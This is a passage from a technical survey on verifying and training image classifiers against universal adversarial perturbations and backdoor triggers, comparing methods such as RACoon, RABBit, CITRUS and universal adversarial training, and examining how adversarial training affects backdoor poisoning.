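| ConvBig, CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

RACoon improved on the 2023 certificate by 3 to 22 points and took at most 12 seconds per batch. The largest gains were on networks trained for certification. Gains on normally trained and PGD-trained networks were between 3 and 6 points.

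Some of this gain comes from tuning the slopes at all, rather than from linking the runs. In later tests by Suresh and colleagues, with batches of 50, RACoon beat the 2023 certificate by only 0 to 3.6 points. They seem to have given the older certificate tuned slopes too, since its results are never worse than those of a sample-wise method with tuned slopes and sometimes equal them exactly. But the two sets of results don't isolate the effect of joint tuning, because the networks and batch sizes were different.

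### RABBit: splitting the problem into cases

Tuning the slopes can't make a straight line match a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. Branch and bound instead treats the two signs as separate cases, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each.

For picture A, whose margin is 1.5 − max(0, 2v), the earlier bound already failed at v = 0.5. Splitting on the sign of v gives a margin of 1.5 when v ≤ 0 and 1.5 − 2v when v > 0, so the proof now works up to v = 0.75, where the network itself fails. Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers split only the ReLUs that seem to matter most and bound the rest with straight lines.

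Sample-wise verifiers have used branch and bound for years. RABBit, the verifier of Suresh and colleagues, brings it to shared perturbations in two ways:

- Strong bounding splits ReLUs in several runs at once and computes RACoon's joint bound for every combination of cases. This gives tight bounds but spreads the effort thinly. With 1,000 combinations and three runs, each run gets only about ten cases.
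- Strong branching handles each run by itself, so the same 1,000 cases would give each run about 333. It keeps the slopes that RACoon found and uses the splits only to raise the constant b in each bound.

A mixed-integer program then combines the results. When strong bounding proves that no single pattern works on all the pictures in a group, a constraint is added to the program requiring at least one of those pictures to count as correctly classified.

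Suresh and colleagues compared RABBit with earlier verifiers on batches of 50 pictures, allowing 50 minutes per batch. The table gives averages over ten batches. The sample-wise column shows the best result from several verifiers that do not account for the perturbation being shared. SABR is another method of training for certification, and CITRUS is a version aimed at shared perturbations.

| Network and training | Budget | 2023 certificate | RACoon | Best sample-wise | RABBit |
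|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10, normal | 1/255 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 5/255 | 50.4% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10, CITRUS | 2/255 | 77.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 2/255 | 53.2% | 54.8% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| ConvSmall, digits, normal | 18/255 | 60.0% | 60.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| ConvSmall, digits, SABR | 38/255 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
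| ConvSmall, digits, CITRUS | 38/255 | 41.6% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

RABBit certified 4.8 to 30 points more than RACoon on all nine networks tested. Most of that improvement comes from branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, a sample-wise verifier that also uses branch and bound, beat RACoon on every network even though it treats the pictures as unrelated. RABBit's lead over the best sample-wise result was only 0.6 to 4.8 points.

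So accounting for the shared pattern helps less once the bounds for single pictures are tight, but it still helps with pairs like C and D, which no sample-wise method can handle.

These are percentages of the pictures that the network classifies correctly without any perturbation. The CITRUS-trained CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 63.9%, so 83.6% of its correct answers is roughly 53% of all pictures. For the small DiffAI network, 59.8% is about 27% of all pictures.

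### SABRE: splitting on differences

RABBit splits on the sign of a neuron's input in one run. In August 2026 Fukuda and colleagues published SABRE, which splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's inputs in two runs. If a ReLU's input is larger in the first run than in the second, its output can't be smaller in the first run, and the outputs can't differ by more than the inputs do. When either input could be larger, RaVeN's straight lines also allow combinations that can't occur, and splitting on the sign removes them.

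SABRE proves global robustness. A network is globally robust in a region if, for any two inputs in the region that differ by at most ε in each value, a chosen output differs by at most δ. This differs from robustness to a UAP because the definition involves no correct labels and no shared pattern. In the image tests, the region was a small box around one picture, extending at most 12/256 in each direction, so the property tested was more local than its name suggests.

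The tests covered 817 problems, from networks for aircraft collision avoidance to classifiers of digits, road signs and CIFAR-10 pictures. RaVeN alone solved 115, and SABRE solved another 204. Fukuda and colleagues couldn't run RABBit on this property, so they adapted its method of splitting single runs, which solved 93 problems beyond RaVeN's. SABRE did better than this adaptation on four of the five collections but worse on CIFAR-10, where it solved 23 additional problems and the adaptation solved 28. SABRE fell behind there on the smallest input differences, solving 5 problems to the adaptation's 16 at 1/256, but it solved 8 to 4 at 3/256.

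A verifier for UAPs might therefore also gain from splitting on differences, though these results don't guarantee it. When two runs share a perturbation v, it cancels out of their difference, so the difference is known exactly at the input and after the first weighted sum. Splitting on its sign could help only in deeper layers. Fukuda and colleagues suggest choosing between the two kinds of split as the proof proceeds, which seems the more promising route for UAPs too.

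### Proving that no patch trigger exists

The certificates so far limit the change to each pixel, so they don't cover bright patches. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) instead limits the size of the patch and lets its pixels take any value. Given a patch size, a target class and a success rate θ, the method tries to prove that no such patch makes the network assign at least a fraction θ of pictures to that class. The patch can be anywhere, but it must be in the same place in every picture.

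The method draws a small random set of K pictures and asks whether any single patch could succeed on all of them:

1. Choose one position for the patch. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 676 possible positions on a digit of 28 by 28.
2. Let the pixels under the patch take any value and compute limits on the network's outputs for each picture. This step uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with ranges and linear limits that are certain to contain them.
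3. If the target class can't win on one of the pictures, rule out the position. Otherwise, ask a solver whether one set of patch pixels could satisfy the conditions for all K pictures.
4. Repeat for every position. The set is safe if all of them are ruled out.

If the solver can't rule out a position, an optimiser looks for an actual trigger there. It may not find one, because the limits in step 2 are loose. If it doesn't, the answer for that set is "unknown".

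One safe set of five pictures proves little, since a trigger that works 90% of the time will often fail on at least one of the five. The argument therefore uses many random sets. A patch that works on a share θ of pictures works on all K pictures in a random set with probability θ^K, so at most a share 1 − θ^K of sets can be safe. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this limit is 41%. If the method proves that clearly more than 41% of random sets are safe, no patch of that size has a success rate of 90%.

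Pham and Sun draw sets until a statistical test gives a result, with error rates set at 1%. In their worked example, the test accepted one target class after 95 sets, the minimum it allows, so all of them must have been safe. Another class took 188 sets. Ruling out weaker triggers takes more sets, at least 155 with θ = 0.8.

There is often a patch that works on one or two pictures, so sets are rarely safe when K is very small. A larger K makes sets easier to prove safe, but each set takes longer to check and the test needs more sets.

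Pham and Sun tried the full method on six small digit networks, with three or five hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons. In the best setting, with θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it verified three networks as backdoor-free for all ten target classes and a fourth for nine. It ran out of time on many of the other tasks. Running it on the ReLU network with five layers of 50 neurons took almost six hours on a 16-core machine.

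They also ran a simpler test on 51 networks, some of them convolutional or with 1,024 neurons per layer. It used one fixed set of 100 digits and no statistics. They proved 455 of 510 combinations of network and target class safe, including all those for the larger networks. But this only rules out a patch that works on every relevant digit in the set. A patch that fails on a single digit could still be a highly effective trigger.

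All these networks were trained on clean data, but in one of them the method found two patches that succeeded at least 80% of the time. Pham and Sun suggest that universal perturbations explain these patches, which also fit the description of the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found. A proof that no trigger exists has to rule out such accidental patterns as well as planted ones.

Pham and Sun also poisoned 45 networks with a white square in one corner. The attack worked in 33 of them, and the optimiser recovered the exact square in all 33, taking about 50 seconds on average. But they had already removed the digits on which the planted trigger failed, which made the search easier than it would be for someone who didn't know the trigger.

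The method can handle some other triggers with small changes. A user can cover a trigger of unknown shape with a larger square, although the proof is then more likely to fail. For a source-specific backdoor, drawing pictures only from the source class is enough. The method can also handle a blended trigger if the user knows the blending strength. Pham and Sun leave out triggers that vary freely from picture to picture.

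### Certificates that depend on training

Randomised smoothing offers a different kind of guarantee. It adds random noise many times and takes the most common answer, which a small change by an attacker can't easily overturn. To protect against backdoors, the noise must be added to the training data as well as the test picture. Each certificate then covers one picture and gives a bound on how much an attacker could have altered the data without changing the answer.

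The developer therefore needs control of the training process. Someone who has downloaded a finished network can't use such a certificate, but can use Pham and Sun's method. That method can only accept or reject a finished model, whereas smoothing lets a developer train a protected model on untrusted data, even if some of it is poisoned.

Smoothing had achieved little against backdoors when Pham and Sun compared the approaches. They report that a 2020 method by Wang and others certified only two-pixel triggers, on a two-layer network with two classes, after rounding every input value to 0 or 1. Banerjee and Singh cite two later smoothing methods, CRFL and BagFlip, and note that the guarantees from such methods hold only with some probability and only for the smoothed model, which takes a lot of computation to run.

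### What the proofs cover so far

The table gives the largest cases in these experiments.

| What the method proves | Largest network | Perturbation or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy under a shared faint pattern (RACoon, RABBit) | About 2.5 million weights | Up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 51/255 on ten-class digits |
| No patch trigger above a stated success rate (Pham and Sun) | Five hidden layers of 50 neurons | Patch of 3 by 3 pixels on digits, with any pixel values |
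| An unchanged answer despite poisoned training data (smoothing, 2020) | Two layers, two classes | Two pixels, with inputs rounded to 0 or 1 |

The guarantees for the largest budgets are not the strongest, and they don't extend to the largest networks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, RACoon certified at most 30% accuracy, and only for small networks. RACoon and RABBit don't scale to ImageNet classifiers. The results in the table's three rows also don't cover the stickers that Gu and colleagues put on road signs, because the stickers span far more than nine pixels and the images are photographs.

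## Comparing defences against universal adversarial perturbations

The verifiers described so far leave the network unchanged, but a developer can also train the network so that shared patterns do less damage. Researchers compare these defences by either attacking the trained networks or computing certificates for them, and the two approaches can give very different results. For one training method, the published figures are 91.6% accuracy under attack and 0.87% certified accuracy, on the same dataset and with the same budget.

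### Two training objectives

The effect of adversarial training depends on whether the perturbation may differ from picture to picture. In the table below, E is the average over the training pictures, and v must stay within the budget.

| | Sample-wise perturbations | One shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Training minimises | E [ max over v of L(x + v, y; θ) ] | max over v of E [ L(x + v, y; θ) ] |
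| In words | The average of each picture's worst loss | The worst average loss that one pattern can cause |

Suppose an attacker has two patterns to use on two pictures, A and B. The first pattern causes a loss of 3 on A and 1 on B, and the second causes a loss of 1 on A and 3 on B. The expected worst case is 3, because each picture gets the pattern with the higher loss on it. The worst-case expectation is 2, because either pattern has an average loss of 2 across the two pictures.

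PGD training minimises the expected worst-case loss, with a separate perturbation for each input. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen found in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) that this also limits the damage from patterns shared across inputs. But it makes the network resist combinations of perturbations that no single pattern could produce, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

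### Shared adversarial training

Minimising the worst-case expectation directly would require computing a new universal perturbation after every change to the weights, which takes too long. Earlier defences trained networks on some perturbations computed in advance, but the networks stayed vulnerable to others.

Mummadi and colleagues compromise by splitting each training batch into groups and computing one perturbation per group, so a batch of 128 pictures in groups of 64 gets two perturbations. Groups of one give ordinary PGD training. Doubling the group size can lower the worst-case loss but never raise it, because two smaller groups could always both use the larger group's perturbation. Larger groups therefore move the objective from the expected worst-case loss towards the worst-case expected loss, with about as much computation as PGD training.

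Sharing one pattern across several pictures creates a problem because the loss has no upper limit. In a group of four pictures, one pattern might make the network very wrong on one picture (a loss of 9.2) and leave the other three correct (0.1 each), for an average of 2.4. Another might fool the network on all four, with a loss of 1.9 each. A search for the highest average picks the first pattern, although the second fools the network on more pictures. Mummadi and colleagues cap each picture's loss at about 1.6, which lowers the first average to 0.5 and the second only to 1.6.

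Robustness here means the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack found a shared pattern that caused 75% errors. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 93.3% clean accuracy, this budget was 14.9/255. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7/255 without reducing clean accuracy, or to 44.1/255 with clean accuracy reduced to 89.9%. A PGD-trained network with 89.7% clean accuracy reached 38.1/255. Two earlier defences did worse than both and took more than 16 times as long per pass through the training data.

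These budgets are upper limits because they come from attacks, and they are noisy. In one series of PGD-trained networks, the measured budget fell from 93.3 to 63.8 when training used slightly larger perturbations, so a gap of six between two networks means little by itself. The advantage of large groups is more convincing because it held across dozens of settings. It also held on a 200-class subset of ImageNet for networks that kept most of their clean accuracy.

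The choice of objective matters most in an experiment on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel and the attacker wants it to output a completely different scene. With a shared pattern, the attack needed a budget of 19.9 against the undefended network, 62.5 after PGD training and 111.7 after shared training. With sample-wise perturbations, PGD training was the better defence of the two, as the attack needed a budget of 11 after PGD training but only 5.9 after shared training.

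Mummadi and colleagues suggest that training on shared perturbations mainly makes a network resistant to added structure, so it helps less against perturbations that erase existing structure. A perturbation made for one image can blur that image's edges, but a shared perturbation has to add its own structure because the edges are in different places in each image.

### Universal adversarial training

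Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, go further and keep a single pattern v throughout training. Each step of universal adversarial training (UAT) works as follows:

1. Take a batch of pictures and add the current v to all of them.
2. Change the weights slightly to lower the loss.
3. Change v slightly to raise the loss, and bring it back within the budget.
4. Carry v over to the next batch.

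UAT improves the pattern as the network trains, so no step needs a long search. It takes about twice as long as normal training, while PGD training with seven gradient steps per picture takes about four times as long as UAT. A faster version updates the weights and the pattern at the same time and takes almost no longer than normal training, but its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 86.1%, compared with 91.8% for regular UAT.

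Mummadi and colleagues had doubted that a slowly changing pattern could keep up with the network. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a different weakness: one pattern doesn't affect all classes equally. When they attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell for every class except "bird". Training on such a pattern exposes the network to only weak attacks on some classes, so they keep a separate pattern for each class.

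An attacker couldn't use these class-wise patterns without knowing each image's correct class, so they are useful only for training. The objective again lies between the two in the table above, since it amounts to shared adversarial training with one group per class.

Both teams tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, though the networks and the attacks were not identical.

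| Training | Clean (Shafahi) | Under attack (Shafahi) | Clean (Benz) | Under attack (Benz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| FGSM, sample-wise | 91.4% | 51.0% | – | – |
| PGD, sample-wise | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| UAT | 93.5% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Class-wise UAT | – | – | 94.9% | 94.8% |

In tests by Benz and colleagues, the UAT network was more accurate than the PGD-trained network, both on clean pictures and under attack. But its accuracy dropped more under attack, by 4.6 points compared with 0.7, so ranking the defences by drop alone would have put PGD training first.

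Class-wise UAT lost only 0.1 points of accuracy, and Benz and colleagues describe the network as almost immune. This result depends on the strength of their attack, which reduced a normally trained network to 20.2% accuracy, whereas Shafahi and colleagues reduced a similar one to 9.2%. On CIFAR-100, the class-wise network still fell from 77.1% to 74.0%.

Because UAT requires little computation, Shafahi and colleagues could train on all of ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 10/255. They noted that no network could withstand sample-wise attacks at that budget. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, UAT reduced clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5% and raised accuracy under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%.

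### Training for a proof

All the methods above use an attack to estimate the maximum in the objective. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the estimate can be too low. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the maximum.

In IBP, the limits carried through the network end in a range for every class score. If l is the lower limit for the true class and u_j the upper limit for a wrong class j, the loss is

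ln( 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(u_j − l) )

When every u_j is below l, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

The intervals ignore how values depend on one another. Suppose two neurons output a + 2 and a + 1, with a between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 1, but subtracting the interval 0 to 2 from the interval 1 to 3 gives −1 to 3. *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, a tutorial notebook, describes the method as fast but often able to certify only a small part of the data. IBP training adjusts the weights to keep the intervals narrow, and this restriction lowers clean accuracy.

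IBP treats perturbations as sample-wise. CITRUS, the method introduced in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, is the first certified training method for shared ones. It starts from the observation that a pattern that fools the network on only one picture is no universal threat. Each picture therefore has to withstand only the perturbations that work on other pictures:

1. For every picture in a small batch, find a perturbation that fools the network on it.
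2. Add each perturbation to all the other pictures in the batch, but not to the picture it came from.
3. Put a small interval around each of these altered pictures and compute the IBP loss.
4. Add up the losses and update the weights.

Leaving out a picture's own perturbation greatly improves clean accuracy. Putting it back into CITRUS's training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.1% to 50.2% and raised certified accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.1%. The small intervals, an idea from the earlier method SABR, also help to preserve clean accuracy. Because they cover only part of the budget, a low training loss does not guarantee robustness over all of it, and a verifier has to compute the certificate after training.

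The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. TAPS, another certified training method, uses intervals in the first layers and a PGD attack in the rest. The certified figures are averages over sets of five images, with RACoon as the verifier.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| UAT | 94.28% | 0.87% |
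| Class-wise UAT | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| IBP | 48.94% | 39.05% |
| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

CITRUS had the best clean accuracy of the certified methods by about 10 points, but its certified accuracy was 1.7 points lower than SABR's. With the smaller budget of 2/255, it was ahead on both, with 83.45% clean and 66.98% certified accuracy. Training CITRUS at 8/255 took almost 20 hours, compared with about four for SABR.

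A difference of a point or two between certified methods may not show that one is better. Mao, Balauca and Vechev warn in *CTBench* that researchers often evaluate these methods with different training schedules, different verifiers and poorly tuned settings.

### Both measures on the same networks

Zeng and colleagues measured attacked accuracy and the CRR on the same set of defences. They trained ResNet-4B networks with six methods, including UAT-FGSM and UAT-PGD, which differ in how they update the shared pattern. They then ran the three attacks they had used to check their certificates. The first comparison used a budget of 16/255.

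| Training | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack | Drop in points | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.03% | 98.62% | 0.41 | 0.33% |
| FGSM | 98.97% | 98.87% | 0.10 | 27.33% |
| PGD | 98.88% | 98.82% | 0.06 | 30.67% |
| UAT-FGSM | 98.99% | 98.82% | 0.17 | 24.00% |
| UAT-PGD | 98.99% | 98.89% | 0.10 | 28.99% |
| IBP | 98.64% | 98.59% | 0.05 | 95.66% |

Ranking the defences by drop gives the same order as ranking them by CRR, apart from a tie between FGSM and UAT-PGD. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the CRR can serve as an indicator for comparing defences. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the drops are all under half a point. If the attacks used 10,000 test pictures, the difference between IBP and PGD is a single picture. Two of the three attacks slightly raised the IBP network's accuracy. The CRRs of the four adversarially trained networks are also close together,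 with standard deviations of up to 6.3 points.

At 80/255 the attacks finally did some damage.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack | Drop in points | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.03% | 26.46% | 72.57 | 0% |
| FGSM | 98.94% | 79.22% | 19.72 | 0% |
| PGD | 98.75% | 95.13% | 3.62 | 0% |
| UAT-FGSM | 99.20% | 96.68% | 2.52 | 0% |
| UAT-PGD | 99.02% | 97.50% | 1.52 | 0% |
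| IBP | 96.04% | 94.83% | 1.21 | 40.67% |

Here the CRR distinguishes IBP from the other five networks but doesn't distinguish those five from one another, although one lost almost three quarters of its accuracy under attack and another lost 1.5 points. IBP also has the smallest drop in accuracy, but only because it started lower. It ranks fourth in accuracy under attack, behind both UAT networks and the PGD-trained one.

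The comparison between FGSM and PGD training depends on which attacks are used. Two of the attacks left the FGSM-trained network with about 98% accuracy, but the third, Cos-UAP, reduced it to 79.22%. Without Cos-UAP, FGSM training would have looked better than PGD training.

Zeng and colleagues report a CRR of zero for both UAT and sample-wise networks at the larger budget in their table, but they write in the main text that the UAT networks achieve a higher CRR, and they infer a trade-off between perturbation size and type of defence. UAT-PGD does have higher accuracy under attack than PGD (97.50% against 95.13%), so their statement would be correct for that measure.

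### The wrong dataset label

Zeng and colleagues label both tables CIFAR-10, which is probably wrong. The IBP network in the first table has a clean accuracy of 98.64%, while the CITRUS paper lists 48.94% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 66.84% at 2/255. The results under attack don't fit CIFAR-10 either. In tests by Shafahi, Benz and their colleagues, undefended CIFAR-10 networks fell to between 9% and 20% accuracy at 8/255, but this network lost 0.41 points at 16/255. In their main CIFAR-10 results, Zeng and colleagues found a CRR of 0% for a PGD-trained ResNet-4B at 3/255, compared with 30.67% at 16/255 in these tables.

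On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the CITRUS paper lists clean accuracies of 98.84% and 97.67% for IBP networks at budgets of about 26/255 and 77/255. Shafahi and colleagues attacked an undefended digit network with 99.3% clean accuracy and needed a budget of 76.5/255 to reduce its accuracy to 5.7%.

Some of the clean scores might be high because accuracy was measured on the CIFAR-10 training images, but that wouldn't explain why the attacks failed on an undefended network. The description with the official code, reds-lab's *Universal_Pert_Cert*, doesn't explain the figures either. The most likely cause is a wrong label.

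The comparison between defences may still be valid, since all six networks presumably used the same data, but it provides little information about CIFAR-10. On digits, a faint pattern has little effect even on an undefended network, which would explain why the drops at 16/255 are so small.

### A weak network or a loose proof

For UAT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the published certificate and attack results put the worst-case accuracy between 0.87% and 91.6%. For CITRUS it lies between 39.88% and 63.12%, the upper limit being its clean accuracy, which accuracy under the worst pattern can't exceed. The ranges overlap, so they don't show which network is more robust. CITRUS is the better choice for somebody who needs a guarantee. But if the attacks on UAT came close to the worst case, a UAT network under attack is far more accurate than a CITRUS network on clean images.

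A certificate can be low largely because the bounds are loose, as RABBit's gains over RACoon showed. Loose bounds probably explain much of the 0.0% for PGD training, since PGD training makes CIFAR-10 networks robust to sample-wise attacks.

Certified training has an advantage in such comparisons. IBP training narrows the intervals used in the proof, so an IBP network is easier to certify even if it is no harder to attack. Zeng and colleagues attribute the high CRR of their IBP networks partly to these tighter bounds. Network size also matters. The clean accuracies for PGD and UAT in the CITRUS comparison match those that Shafahi and colleagues published for wide residual networks, which are far larger than the seven-layer network used for CITRUS. If the certified figures come from the same large networks, the bounds would be especially loose.

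The small size of the sets also lowers the certificate. The hypothetical attacker gets a new pattern for every five pictures, which is much closer to a sample-wise attack than to a universal one. UAT offers little protection against sample-wise attacks, which reduced the accuracy of two UAT networks trained by Shafahi and colleagues to 17.21% and 2.57%. So a certificate of 0.87% could be nearly correct for sets of five and still be far too low for one pattern applied to the whole test set.

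A few checks can help tell these cases apart. If an attack with a shared pattern succeeds, the network is weak. If a tighter verifier raises the certificate, the proof was loose, and if larger sets raise it, the small sets were part of the problem. If none of these happens, the cause remains unknown.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certificates and can be misled by talk of "guaranteed" robustness. It would help to report, for each budget, the clean accuracy, the lowest accuracy under several different attacks, and the certified accuracy, along with the verifier, the number of images in each set and whether the perturbation is shared. Accuracy should be given as a share of all images, because a small drop can hide a low starting point.

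Two networks can be ranked with confidence when the ranges for their worst-case accuracy don't overlap. In the tables from Zeng and colleagues, this happens only at 80/255, where worst-case accuracy is at most 26.46% for the normally trained network and at least 40.67% for the IBP network on batches of 100 pictures. Extending the IBP network's certificate from 100 pictures to the whole population lowers that 40.67% by 11.5 points to about 29%, which is still just above the normal network's upper limit.

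## Tests of whether one defence protects against both attacks

Experiments disagree about whether adversarial training also stops backdoors. It might stop faint triggers, because they can lie within the same perturbation budget as a UAP, but a backdoor attacker also tampers with the developer's training data. On handwritten digits, with the same training budget, PGD training raised one backdoor's success rate from 17% to 67% and lowered another's from 100% to almost zero.

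### When adversarial training helps the attacker

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), trained pairs of networks on poisoned data, one normally and the other with PGD adversarial training. Their plain clean-label attack added a patch to the bottom right corner of pictures from the target class and left every label correct. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on digits and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They poisoned 5% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. The PGD budget was about 77/255 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

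| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Digits, PGD | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On all three datasets, PGD training made the network harder to fool with sample-wise perturbations and easier to backdoor. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the backdoor worked 15.2% of the time after normal training and 88.9% after PGD training. IBP, the method with the highest CRR in the comparison of UAP defences, had the same effect, raising backdoor success on digits from 36.3% to 92.4%.

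Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each network uses. Their saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, show that the PGD-trained network relies more on features that people would also recognise. A patch is a stable, visible feature that always comes with the target label.

This fits the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, which works better when adversarial perturbations make the poisoned pictures hard to recognise. PGD training makes every training picture harder to recognise in much the same way, but a change of 8/255 barely affects a bright patch, so the developer in effect does part of the attacker's work.

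Some results fit this explanation less well. PGD training also made a trigger that removes the blue from a small region more effective, raising its success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%, though a person would hardly rely on such a feature. Robustness and vulnerability to backdoors didn't always rise together either. Adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network raised backdoor success to 99.6%, while accuracy under attack stayed at 0%. On digits, combining these layers with PGD training gave 90.6% accuracy under attack and a backdoor success rate of only 20.8%.

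*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) presents as a general observation that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors. The meta-review of the NeurIPS paper by Weng and colleagues (NeurIPS, 2020) suggests more narrowly that robust networks rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers more readily when the triggers agree with the class label. This is closer to what the experiments tested, since all the patches in the table appeared on correctly labelled pictures.

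The combination of a clean-label attack and PGD training also worked against two methods for filtering poisoned pictures out of the training data. Both methods look for unusual activity inside a network trained on the suspect data. With 5%, 1% and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, poisoned pictures made up 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of those the first method removed. Removing pictures from the target class at random would give about 50%, 10% and 5%, so the method did no better than chance. Against a dirty-label attack on a normally trained network, the same method reached 81.6% at the highest poisoning rate. Weng and colleagues changed both the labels and the training method in this comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of PGD training.

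### Excess capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a backdoor is possible at all. They answer that the learner must have capacity left over after learning the real task.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the second is always 0 in ordinary data. A classifier answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Ordinary pictures have x₁ = 1 when the right answer is "yes" and x₁ = −1 when it is "no", so any positive w₁ works and w₂ can be anything. An attacker adds training pictures with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1 and labels them "yes". The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 fit all the data, because the marked pictures score −1 + 2 = 1. The classifier can learn the attacker's rule without changing its answers on ordinary pictures, since w₂ has no effect when x₂ = 0.

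Manoj and Blum measure this room with what they call memorization capacity. Let h* be the correct classifier and H the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. The capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, with the following property. For every way of assigning a label to each set, some classifier h in H gives all the inputs in each set their assigned label, and

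P[ h(x) = h*(x) ] = 1

for ordinary inputs x. In the example the capacity is at least 1. For a linear classifier with d input values, on data that occupy only s dimensions, it is at least d − s.

Counting only sets that the permitted triggers can produce, an attacker provably can plant a backdoor if the capacity is at least 1 and can't if it is 0. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The capacity is 0 for a linear classifier when ordinary data fill the whole space, because any change to the boundary then mislabels some ordinary inputs.

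The theorems cover tasks with two classes and assume that the learner finds a classifier with no training errors, but they are consistent with several experiments on deep networks. The corner of a handwritten digit image is black in every clean example, much like the unused pixel. In the theory, an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which would help explain how the attack on face recognition by Chen and colleagues could work at such a low poisoning rate.

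### When adversarial training blocks the backdoor

Adversarial training can remove this spare room. If the training perturbations may set x₂ to 1, the learner also sees ordinary "no" pictures with x₂ = 1 and the correct label. These contradict the poisoned pictures, so no classifier can fit both. Manoj and Blum prove that a learner with enough data can then either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or recognise from the high training loss that something is wrong with the data. The proof assumes that the learner knows which triggers are possible and can compute the worst case exactly, which PGD only approximates.

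They tested the idea on handwritten digits. The trigger was an "X" in the top left corner, and they gave every poisoned image the target label, whichever digit it showed. The trigger changed no pixel by more than about 77/255, the same limit they used for PGD training. The table gives the range over all ten target digits.

| Share of training data poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
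| Backdoor success, normal training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor success, PGD training | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–2% | 3–6% |
| Errors on training data, PGD training | 2% | 7% | 17–18% | 22–23% | 32–33% |

In the last row, the PGD-trained network's error rate is almost exactly the share of poisoned data plus the 2% of errors it makes anyway. The network must therefore have learned almost none of the false labels on the poisoned digits. With 30% of the data poisoned, it was still 94% to 96% accurate on clean test digits.

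A developer could also use the training loss as a warning. The share of training pictures whose classification a PGD attack could still change rose from 7–9% on clean data to 38–43% when 30% of the data was poisoned. With 5% poisoned, it was 12–14%, so the developer would need to know the normal figure fairly well to notice the poisoning.

### How closely the trigger resembles the training perturbations

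In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the trigger and the kind of adversarial training. They tried PGD training with a limit on how much each pixel value can change, and spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

With PGD training against a clean-label BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, backdoor success rose with the perturbation budget, as it did in the experiments of Weng and colleagues, and was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. Spatial training reduced backdoor success to 3.0% with a clean accuracy of 84.2%, presumably because moving the pixels distorts a small patch.

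The result was reversed when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image. PGD training at only 4/255 cut its success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, with a clean accuracy of 87.2%, while spatial training didn't work well. Random perturbations were a poor substitute in both cases, leaving the patch with a success rate of 45.0% and the blended picture with 56.9% for a similar loss of clean accuracy.

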